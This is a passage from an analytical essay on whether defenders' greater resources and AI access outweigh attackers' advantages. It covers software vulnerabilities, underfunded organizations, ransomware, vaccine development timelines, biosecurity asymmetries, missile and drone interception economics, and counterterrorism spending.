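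Many owners acted without waiting for a patch. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, Greig reports. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), from the technology publisher TechTarget, lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. This defense needs no AI, but a hospital or a shop may not be able to stay offline for long.

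Installing the patches for two critical PHP flaws was harder than updating a browser. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version, and how to tell whether the patch had worked. The flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5.4, but the official releases covered only 8.2 and later. Adapted fixes were available for some older versions, but other users had to upgrade, which can break a website.

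The feared mass attacks don't seem to have happened. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks on real websites, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted mass hacks.

By December, Irei was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The fast response probably prevented some attacks. But many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP, so attackers should have had plenty of targets even after the careful owners updated. Few reports of attacks followed, which may mean that the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared, or that some victims haven't noticed yet.

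After the repair, another PHP flaw reopened the same route to taking over a server, as Arghire (2026) reported in November in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. Heldt and colleagues found a similar problem in their tests, where a different attack often still worked after the original one had stopped working.

PHP2Shell doesn't cleanly test either kind of access, because Calif had support from an OpenAI program, while attackers could learn about the flaws from leaks and patches without searching for them. A defender's larger compute budget then helps less, because attackers can use the results of the defender's search.

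### Why companies and volunteer projects differ

Mosk's results and Anthropic's dashboard differ partly because they measure different things. The dashboard includes every flaw Anthropic has reported, fixed or not, while Mosk's repair times cover only fixed flaws. Open-source projects also look fast when only fixed flaws are counted. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them.

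Still, companies can probably fix flaws faster because they can search their own code, assign repairs to their own engineers, and release them without asking anyone outside. Anthropic offered this explanation for the early results of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes repairs. In its first three weeks, companies used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so this result is closer to a test of equal access than the results with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic didn't say how serious the flaws were or how many others the companies left unfixed.

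Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who have to decide which reports from strangers to spend their free time on. The 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard average only about seven per project. But maintainers also receive large numbers of low-quality AI-written reports from other people, and they can't tell whether a report is any good without reading it.

Fixing a flaw can require a difficult decision even when the report is good. Google can change Chrome and send the new version to its users. PHP's maintainers have to consider millions of websites and add-ons they don't control, then wait for hosting companies and website owners to install the fix. AI can draft several patches in an afternoon, but in 2024 PHP's team already had several options and couldn't agree on one. Only a few of its developers knew that part of the code well enough to judge the options, and they had other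 work to do.

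## Whether the resources reach the targets that get attacked

The companies that run on PHP have far more money than the volunteers who maintain it, but the two groups don't share a budget. Neither do defenders in general. Gartner's figure of $193 billion for the world's security spending includes banks, cloud companies, hospitals and schools, but a bank's security team doesn't protect a school. Many targets have less money than the gangs that attack them.

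Levy estimates in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* that the world has roughly 359 million businesses. An even split of the $193 billion would give each about $540. The real split is very uneven. Fewer than 35,000 of those businesses, about one in 10,000, employ a chief information security officer, the executive who runs a company's security.

### Defenders with little to spend

American schools are concerned about security but lack the money and staff for it. Their technology leaders have ranked cybersecurity as their top priority since 2018. CoSN, an association for these leaders, surveyed 607 of them for *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). Of those surveyed, 65% said they had too few security staff, and 65% named the lack of a dedicated budget as a barrier. Among districts with fewer than 1,750 students, 78% had only one to three IT employees, who also have to keep the laptops and the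 network running. Saxe's regional hospital network, with its two IT workers, is in much the same position.

The security analyst Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for the level below which organizations can't afford effective security. In *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011), she looked at what such an organization could buy for $2,000 and found mostly old products, such as firewalls, antivirus software, and a scanner that lists problems the owner can't afford to fix. An AI model that finds flaws could likewise give these organizations a list of problems they can't afford to fix.

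Nather also explained why organizations get stuck below the line. They run everything on old machines, add shortcuts, and lose track of how the parts depend on each other. Untangling those dependencies can double the cost of replacing the system, so they keep patching the old one.

According to Levy's account of Nather's later work, these organizations lack expertise, the ability to change their own systems, and influence over suppliers, as well as money. Equal access to AI could make expertise much easier to get. It would do less for a clinic that rents its network from a landlord, or one whose X-ray machine no longer gets updates from its manufacturer.

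Levy hopes AI can make the decisions a security chief would make for companies that will never hire one. His employer, Sophos, sells products meant to do this. He adds that size alone doesn't determine which companies fall below the cybersecurity poverty line, since some manufacturers with 200 employees are above it and some global companies are below it.

### Who gets hit

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a good test of where attackers go because the gangs can choose among millions of targets. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, 48% of which involved ransomware. In the report, about 96% of ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 employees.

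But this doesn't mean that a small firm is more likely to be a victim than a large one. Small organizations would make up most victims even if attackers chose at random, because they are the "overwhelming majority" of British businesses and charities, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* from the British government's science and technology department (DSIT). DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that larger businesses report more trouble.

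| Size of UK business | Reported a breach or attack in the past year | Victim of a cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 42% | 17% |
| Small | 46% | 24% |
| Medium | 65% | 41% |
| Large | 69% | 48% |

Large firms have more employees who might open a fraudulent email, and they probably notice more of the attacks they suffer. So the true difference in risk between large and small firms may be smaller than it looks.

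Larger organizations seem better at stopping an attack once it begins. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026*, 46% of organizations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped the attack before it led to encryption or extortion, compared with 34% of those with 100 to 250 employees. That 12-point advantage is modest for organizations with perhaps 20 times the staff.

Mid-sized companies may be in the worst position. *Three-quarters of Ransomware Attacks Target Mid-Market Firms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on data from Black Kite, a company that tracks security risks among suppliers. A passage in *All Those Companies that Can't Afford Dedicated Security*, a post on Schneier's blog, suggests that this is because a company with a few hundred to a couple of thousand employees has data worth stealing but often no dedicated security staff. Manufacturers were the largest group of victims in Black Kite's data,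 with 1,660 of the 7,551 that became public in the year to March 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Manufacturing Continues to Lead in Ransomware Attacks*).

British police received 323 reports from corporate ransomware victims in the same year, more than half of them from small and mid-sized companies (Muncaster, 2026, *Over 300 UK Firms Hit by Ransomware in a Year*). In DSIT's survey, about 1% of businesses had experienced a ransomware attack, which would be roughly 14,000 across the UK. The two figures cover slightly different periods and may define an attack differently, but the gap suggests that most victims never contact the police.

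Utilities have a different problem. In Verizon's data, 71% of breaches at utilities had espionage as a motive, compared with 2% in healthcare. Spies often work for states, so a small water company could face a much richer attacker than a hospital does. (The category also includes power companies, and these may account for much of the spying.)

### Total, best and weakest effort

How much a rich defender can do for a poor one depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer security. In Varian's example of a city's defensive walls, protection depends on total effort if a wall's strength comes from the combined work of all its builders, on the weakest effort if the enemy will climb over the lowest section, and on the best effort if there are several walls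 and only the highest matters.

Suppose that a bank, a supplier and a clinic share a computer network. Keeping it secure is worth $100,000 to the bank, $25,000 to the supplier and $4,000 to the clinic. Each unit of effort costs $1,000, and the network stays secure with probability

x / (x + 1),

where x is the total, best or weakest effort, depending on the case. If security is worth v thousand dollars to a defender, more effort pays for itself until x reaches √v − 1. The bank therefore wants 9 units, the supplier 4 and the clinic 1.

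| Protection depends on | What each defender does | Chance the network stays secure | Chance if they maximized their joint benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Bank provides 9 units, the others none | 90% | 91% |
| Best effort | Bank provides 9 units, the others none | 90% | 91% |
| Weakest effort | Each provides 1 unit | 50% | 85% |

In the first two cases, the bank protects everyone because it has the most to lose, and the others benefit without paying. In the weakest-effort case, the clinic sets the level for all three. The bank could spend $9,000 on its own part of the network, but an intruder would come in through the clinic, so the extra $8,000 would achieve nothing. Even this result is somewhat optimistic, because Hirshleifer found that such groups can settle at any level from zero up to what the least motivated member wants, since nobody gains by doing more than the others.

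The bank can do better by paying the clinic $3,000 for three more units of effort. The supplier will then find it worthwhile to provide four units as well, and the network will stay secure 80% of the time. The bank's expected benefit after costs rises from $49,000 to $73,000. A rich defender's resources can therefore help even in the weakest-effort case, but only if it spends them on someone else's security.

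In Varian's model, identical defenders would choose the level of effort that is best for the group, however many there were, as long as they coordinated on the highest level each was willing to match. If their costs vary, adding defenders makes a weakest-effort system less reliable, because the group becomes more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive. A larger total budget doesn't fix this if most of it belongs to defenders who were already well protected.

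Much of large companies' AI work is closer to the best-effort case, because one company can find a flaw in a widely used program and the fix can protect every user who installs it. Keeping intruders out of a network that many organizations share is closer to the weakest-effort case.

### When someone else pays for the breach

A company has too little reason to protect itself if others bear part of the cost of a breach. Suppose a manufacturer can spend $100,000 a year to reduce its annual chance of a serious breach by five percentage points. A breach would cost the manufacturer $1 million and its suppliers and customers another $4 million. The manufacturer won't buy the protection because it would save the company an average of only $50,000 a year, even though it would save the manufacturer, its suppliers and its customers a combined $250,000.

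The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how far the costs can spread. The DBIR puts the loss at an estimated £1.9 billion and says the disruption reached about 5,000 organizations. The British government supported the company and its suppliers with loans.

Most attacks cost the victim very little, which weakens the incentive further. In DSIT's survey, the median business that suffered a breach or attack put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0, and only about 5% put it at £4,000 or more. A small firm seeing these figures might reasonably spend its money elsewhere. But the survey can't measure rare, very expensive attacks well, and it doesn't count losses to the victim's customers.

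The law can change these incentives, and Varian shows that the right rule depends on how efforts combine. Under total effort, a court could fine whoever can prevent failures most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. Under weakest effort, making one party compensate the others doesn't work in general, because people who expect full compensation have no reason to protect themselves. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, in which the court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls short pays for the damage. But a clinic below the security poverty line may be unable to meet the standard, and a fine would leave it with even less to spend.

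### Ways to pool resources

Small defenders can also get protection from an organization that serves many of them. A clinic can't afford a $100,000 security analyst, but 200 clinics could share ten analysts for $5,000 per clinic. In DSIT's survey, 44% of micro businesses already had an outside security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. An earlier CoSN survey found that 44% of US school districts outsourced their security monitoring. A provider can also use what it learns from an attack on one client to protect the rest.

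It is harder to show that moving to a provider reduces harm. ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports IBM's finding that 30% of breaches involved data on the victim's own premises, more than any other location. IBM points out that the victim's own staff must then do all the patching. But these breaches cost the least, at an average of $4.56 million. We can't tell from these figures where data is safest without knowing how much of it companies keep in each place.

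Automatic updates reach people who would never hire a provider. Without them, many flaws go unfixed. In 2025, according to Verizon, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organization had 50% more of these flaws to fix, which may explain much of the decline. Chrome's updates avoid most of this work because the owner only has to restart the browser. In Varian's terms, this makes security depend less on every user's effort and more on Google's.

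A third way is to pay for security work on shared open-source code, but each company may wait for another to pay. Suppose 100 companies use the same software library, its security is worth $100,000 to each, and the costs and probabilities are the same as in the network example. One company would buy 9 units of effort and the other 99 would buy none, leaving the library with a 10% chance of failing. The best amount for the group is 99 units, which would cut that chance to 1% and cost each company $990 if they split the bill equally. AI companies now pay for some of this work, as OpenAI did for the audit that produced a working exploit for PHP.

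Governments can fund protection that nobody else will pay for, but their programs don't always reach the smallest organizations. Only 1% of businesses in DSIT's survey named Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as a source of advice. Cyber Essentials, the government's certificate for basic security, had reached 35% of large businesses, 12% of small ones and 5% of businesses overall.

American schools seem to get more help after an attack than before one. CoSN found that 45% of attacked districts worked with state or federal partners to respond. CoSN's *The Cost of Federal Cuts* proposes that California pay county education offices to act as security hubs that give small districts ready-made response plans and run practice exercises. Such funding can be fragile, since 29% of school technology leaders said the end of emergency government money put their cybersecurity budgets at risk.

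### Whether protection trickles down

Breunig and the entrepreneur Steve Blank disagree about how far spending by the best-funded organizations helps everyone else. Breunig was responding to developers who want to replace shared libraries with their own AI-written code, after attackers had tampered with some widely used ones. He argues that if every company that relies on a library pays for AI to search it for flaws, the library will probably be safer than anything one company could afford to secure by itself. He admits that attackers will also spend more on a popular library because it is a more valuable target.

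Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) that early access to Mythos Preview will help the largest companies, but that their systems are only a small part of what attackers can reach. The rest includes county water utilities, regional hospitals, school districts and emergency call centers, which run software that "nobody has time to patch". He expects that software to stay unpatched for years, and concludes that better security at the largest companies does not spread to these smaller organizations.

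Whether defenders' resources protect a target depends partly on the software it uses. A school district that uses Chrome benefits from Google's searches for vulnerabilities without doing anything. But the district may also keep student records on a ten-year-old server, and a fix for that server's software helps only if someone installs it.

The evidence on ransomware favors Blank. In the *2026 DBIR*, 38% of small and mid-sized ransomware victims had compromised passwords or other credentials, and 29% had unpatched flaws in devices that connect their networks to the internet. Searching shared code more thoroughly for flaws doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password, and it does little to protect a device if a fix already exists and nobody has installed it.

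Breunig's argument is stronger as advice about which software to use. A small firm with no money for security is probably better off with a popular library that updates itself than with AI-written code that only the firm will check. The firm would still need someone to set up the software correctly and notice an intruder.

Blank thinks the main limit on defenders will be how quickly they can change their systems, rather than their budgets or access to AI. He recommends that each organization measure the time between identifying a needed change and completing it. But for the organizations he worries about, that delay depends partly on money, because the person who should install the patch may be the only IT employee.

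### What pooling costs

When many organizations depend on one provider's product, an attacker who gets into that product can reach all of them. The ransomware gang CL0P makes money this way, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). It buys a zero-day in a product that many companies use to store or transfer files, steals as much data as it can before anyone notices, and then demands money from each company separately.

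In the gang's first such campaign, in 2021, the exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars and reached more than 100 organizations. At $300,000, that is less than $3,000 per victim. Coveware, an extortion-response firm, estimates that nearly 25% of the victims paid and that the gang probably made tens of millions of dollars. The latest campaign, in late 2025, used a flaw in Oracle's business software. Coveware thinks these campaigns are becoming less effective, but the campaigns show that attackers, like defenders, can spread their costs over many targets.

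Dependence on suppliers is a growing part of the problem. Verizon found that the share of breaches involving a third party rose from about 30% to 48% in a year. Only 23% of the third parties it looked at had fully fixed missing or weak multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) on their cloud accounts. In DSIT's survey, only 15% of businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further down the supply chain.

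These connections also give rich organizations a reason to care about the security of poor ones. In a conference talk that Jisc summarizes, Nather compared insecurity to pollution and argued that being better defended than others doesn't keep an organization safe, because there are more than enough attackers to target everyone. A company with excellent security can still suffer from a breach in software it didn't know it relied on.

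Pooling also concentrates work on the people who maintain shared code. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) gives the example of cURL, a networking tool in billions of devices. The project used to pay people who reported real security flaws, and historically about 15% of reports were valid. In 2025, large numbers of AI-written reports began arriving, many describing flaws that didn't exist, and the valid share fell to 5%. If each report takes two hours to check, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about 13 hours to 40.

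The maintainers tried submission forms, AI detectors and reputation checks, but none worked well enough. In early 2026 they stopped paying for reports. The reports kept coming, but their quality improved so much that the maintainers were soon spending several hours a day on good ones. Good reports improve security, but they create even more work than false ones because someone has to fix the flaws.

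Happe and colleagues argue that anyone can generate a plausible report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a project with reports, or by hiding a new flaw in a patch that looks helpful. They cite research in which attacks using such patches cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defenses caught only around 62%. The cURL maintainers have started using AI tools themselves, which may reduce the time each report takes. Until such tools are reliable enough to replace human review, a company that pays for more searches of open-source code will help most if it also pays for the maintainers' time.

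## Attacks where computing power is not the main constraint

A software company can copy a finished patch to a million computers for almost nothing. Physical defenses cost more to expand, because someone has to make each vaccine dose and interceptor and hire each guard. A government could therefore have far more computing power than its attackers and still lack the factories and people it needs to defend itself.

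### The limit on speeding up physical defenses

Suppose a country needs 300 days to develop and produce a vaccine. Thirty of those days are computational work, and the other 270 go to laboratory tests, manufacturing and trials. If AI makes the computational work s times as fast, the number of days the program takes is

270 + 30/s.

At ten times the speed, the total is 273 days, and at a hundred times it is 270.3, so a country that can afford a hundredfold speed-up finishes less than three days before one that can afford only a tenfold speed-up. Even unlimited compute leaves 270 days, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

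Saving 30 days is still worthwhile. If cases double every 30 days, a vaccine that is ready 30 days earlier arrives when there are half as many cases.

Compute could also save more than 30 days if it makes the physical work more likely to succeed. If half of all candidate vaccines failed at the end of the 300 days and developers then had to start again, they would need 600 days on average. If AI raised the success rate to 75%, the average would fall to 400 days. Developers usually test several candidates at once, though, so a failure delays them by less than 300 days.

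### How long vaccines take

The first COVID-19 vaccines took a record 326 days, according to *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). CEPI funds vaccine development and wants the world to be able to do this in 100 days. Modelling it cites suggests that meeting this target for COVID-19 would have saved 8 million lives and $13 trillion.

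Faster design would barely help developers reach that goal. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) points out that Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours. Developers need to cut 226 days from the record, and eliminating a design stage that short would save only a day and a half.

The response to a 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how the rest of the time is spent. The outbreak involves Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most earlier Ebola epidemics. No vaccine against Bundibugyo virus had been approved when the outbreak began.

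| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | 36 hours |
| Making enough of Oxford University's Bundibugyo vaccine to begin trials | 14 days |
| First reported Bundibugyo case to first trial dose | 80 days |
| Developing the first COVID-19 vaccines | 326 days |

The 80 days were less than half the time the same stage took in the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, according to Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026). But 100 days after the World Health Organization declared an emergency, the two leading vaccines were still in Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, and the larger trials that would show whether they work were still in preparation. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports that by September 13 there were more than 7,200 confirmed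 cases and 3,500 deaths, and still no licensed vaccine.

Some of the delays had little to do with science. Laboratories had blood samples from survivors of earlier outbreaks but needed agreements to move them across borders. Capacity for testing vaccines before human trials was scarce at first. Money was also short, and in August CEPI was asking for $128 million to keep its vaccine program on schedule. A few weeks later, OpenAI set aside almost eight times that amount, $1 billion, for cyber defenders, but it was in AI access, which a clinic running a vaccine trial can't use to pay its nurses.

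CEPI credits the faster response mainly to preparations made before the outbreak, including research on related viruses and vaccine platforms (standard designs that developers can adapt to a new virus). An article in War on the Rocks (2026), whose author has a financial stake in RNA medicines, claims that one of these platforms, mRNA, can generate new defenses in days instead of years. The Bundibugyo timeline suggests that a vaccine can be designed that quickly, but that it takes longer to become available to people.

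AI has also begun to help with vaccine design and trial planning. Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Cambridge have run the first human test of a vaccine designed entirely by AI. Such a design may protect against more viruses, but it still has to go through trials. PATH's *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* describes how PATH, a global health nonprofit, and CEPI assessed AI for drafting trial plans. Drafting these plans faster could save more time than designing vaccines faster, because paperwork can hold up a trial after the vaccine is ready.

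The Bundibugyo outbreak shows that a rich world can respond slowly to a known virus, in a family scientists have studied for more than a decade, even when nobody is trying to hinder the response. Because the outbreak is natural, it doesn't test the effects of equal or privileged access to AI.

### Whether biology favors the attacker

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biology. That study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, identifies five differences between attackers and defenders, which Turner (2025) summarizes in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

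Four of the differences favor attackers. A pathogen spreads by itself, while a vaccine must be tested, approved, manufactured and distributed. An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to prepare, while billions of vaccine doses cost billions of dollars. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and defenders have to prepare for all of them. Finally, attackers can keep trying after repeated failures, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

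The study accepts that defenders have more money, better equipment and open access to science, but still concludes that attackers are ahead. It also warns that defenders' resource advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

A count of four to one doesn't settle the balance, because one large advantage can outweigh several small ones. The cost comparison is also between a single attack and protection for the whole world. But the difference in speed is hard to dismiss, because it follows from the same 270 days that compute can't remove. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that a pathogen can multiply the damage before any countermeasure is ready.

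Defenders can avoid some of this problem by buying protection that works against many pathogens and is in place before an attack. Bengio and colleagues mention broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and measures that reduce the spread of disease indoors. RAND has studied how the United States could rely on physical protection in three catastrophic scenarios where vaccines don't arrive early. Clean air in a hospital protects patients even from a virus nobody has identified. The obstacle is the cost of installing the equipment in enough buildings, and governments don't always spend what they could. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* warned that global readiness was becoming more fragile.

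*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who also thinks attack and defense are unequal in biology but that technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their theory doesn't settle whether defenders against pathogens could eventually cover every gap.

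In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about software. He calls for humility because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. He expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge, and wants governments to focus on limiting the production and distribution of those materials. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

Both proposals are sensible, but neither depends on defenders running the same AI models more than attackers do. Controls on materials would help even if both sides had equal compute. Faster approval would shorten the 270 days, although the Bundibugyo vaccines ran into delays before reaching that stage. Zuckerberg also says that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. Casey Newton's objection that society can't fix an engineered pandemic by trial and error applies here.

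### Missiles and drones

With missiles, the defender's problem is making and paying for enough interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider an attack on a warship that defends itself only with missiles. The expected number of hits is

Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it.

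Suppose P is 70%, Q is 100%, and the ship has four interceptors for each incoming missile. Each missile then has a 0.8% chance of getting through. On average, 100 missiles score 0.8 hits and 1,000 score eight, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. In this formula, proportional growth on both sides always helps the attacker.

That would change if the ship could surround itself with enough interceptors to leave no path open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because that many interceptors would get in each other's way or destroy one another, and because a ship can store and launch only a limited number.

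A richer defender can still do well by using more interceptors per missile. With six instead of four, an attack with 1,000 missiles would score only 0.7 hits on average. But how many interceptors the defender can afford depends on their price.

Russia's Shahed-type attack drones cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, according to public estimates. The newest Patriot interceptors cost about $4 million each, 80 to 200 times as much. Suppose an attacker spends $3.5 million on 100 drones, and the defender has ten times that budget. The defender can buy eight of these interceptors, which can stop at most eight drones.

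The result is very different with cheap interceptors. By 2025, Ukraine was using small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. At $2,500 each, sending seven interceptors at each of the 100 attacking drones would cost $1.75 million, half of what the attacker spent. If each interceptor had a 50% chance of success, fewer than one attacking drone would get through on average. The defender would also have to pay for radar and crews, and station them near everything the attacker might hit. Small interceptor drones can't stop ballistic missiles, so Ukraine still needs Patriots.

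Even a $4 million interceptor can be worth buying to protect a valuable target, such as the aircraft carriers Tabarrok discusses, but the defender may run out of interceptors. Russia launched about 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine on one night in September 2025, while the manufacturer of the newest Patriot interceptors produced only about 600 in that whole year. A larger data center would not have increased production much, at least in the short term.

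AI could matter more in defense against swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their movements. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders have a better chance of covering every path with drones than with missiles, because drones can hover, work together and take on several attackers in turn. They call this plausible but far from certain, and note that guns or other weapons may prove more important.

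Coordinating drones is partly a software problem, and under equal AI access both attackers and defenders can copy similar software to every drone they own. Each side still has to build the drones. If swarms follow the pattern of Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, larger swarms will help attackers at first, and will help defenders later only if defenders can build enough drones to fill the airspace around the target.

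### The cost of terrorism

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and the 9/11 Commission estimated that the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000 on them. In 2011, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States had increased its spending on domestic security by more than $1 trillion in the decade after the attacks. That increase is at least 2 million times what the plotters spent.

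The ratio shows that a small group can do terrible harm with little money and provoke a much larger response. It doesn't show that defenders need $2 million to counter each dollar terrorists spend. The plot's cost leaves out the organization behind it. The commission reported a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda had needed about $30 million a year to sustain its activities. Counting ten years at that rate, or $300 million, would lower the ratio to about 3,300 to one. The ratio also compares the cost of one successful plot with security spending that covers many possible attacks.

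Governments may also spend more than they need to. Mueller and Stewart argued that much of the increase was excessive, and some of the cheapest measures seem to have been among the best. In 2008, they estimated that stronger cockpit doors reduced the risk much more than armed marshals on flights, while costing about $40 million a year compared with $900 million for the marshals. We can't tell how many attacks the trillion dollars prevented, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

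More compute might have helped investigators before the attacks. The commission found that government agencies had important information about some of the hijackers but failed to share it or act on it. AI could search such records much faster than people can, but it would not by itself make agencies share them, and the failure to share was a large part of the problem.

Searching for terrorists also produces many false alarms because terrorists are so rare. Suppose software screens 300 million people, 100 of whom are planning attacks, and flags one innocent person in 1,000. It will flag about 300,000 innocent people. More compute can reduce the error rate, but officers still have to investigate everyone the software flags.

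### Attackers' physical steps

Attackers face physical limits too. The September 11 plotters had to enter the United States, train as pilots and avoid arrest for months. Someone planning a biological attack needs equipment and regulated materials, and must do difficult laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the risk depends on a user's expertise, intent and access to laboratories and materials, as well as on what the AI can do.

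These steps also give defenders chances to stop an attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and police can watch and arrest suspects. Each laboratory attempt takes time and materials and may attract attention, whereas a hacker can often try again for a few dollars. This weakens the RAND study's point that attackers can tolerate failure.

AI mainly helps attackers by giving them knowledge, and the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In a study using harmless substitutes for weapons work, AI without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or lets beginners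 do things they otherwise couldn't.

Suppose an attack has two steps that require knowledge, each with a 10% chance of success, and three physical steps, each with a 20% chance. The attack succeeds about once in 12,500 attempts. If AI made the two knowledge steps certain to succeed, the attack would succeed about once in 125 attempts. If better screening and policing then cut the chance at each physical step to 10%, it would succeed about once in 1,000. Physical barriers would still prevent most attacks, but the risk would be 12.5 times what it was before AI.

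Vaccine developers gain less than biological attackers from AI that supplies expert knowledge, because they already employ experts and their longest delays come after the design is finished. They also have more physical work to do, since an attacker doesn't have to run trials, satisfy a regulator or make millions of safe doses. Equal access to such AI may therefore help the attacker more, even if it makes no physical step easier for either side.

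Laboratory automation could change this. Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents that can operate laboratory equipment. Such agents could help companies run more experiments, but they might also replace some of the practical skill that attackers lack. Defenders would have an advantage if most automated laboratories belonged to companies that checked their customers, but would lose much of it if the equipment became cheap enough to buy and run in secret.

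Biological AI tools are already hard to control. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal to let only legitimate scientists use the biological data most useful for causing harm. This form of privileged access could slow research if the checks were too strict.

Defenders have an advantage even if knowledge can't be kept secret, because they can do their physical work openly and years in advance, while attackers usually have to hide theirs. A government can build a vaccine factory, stock interceptors or improve a hospital's ventilation before it knows who will attack or how. Its greater wealth can protect people even where extra compute can't, but only if it spends the money before the attack.
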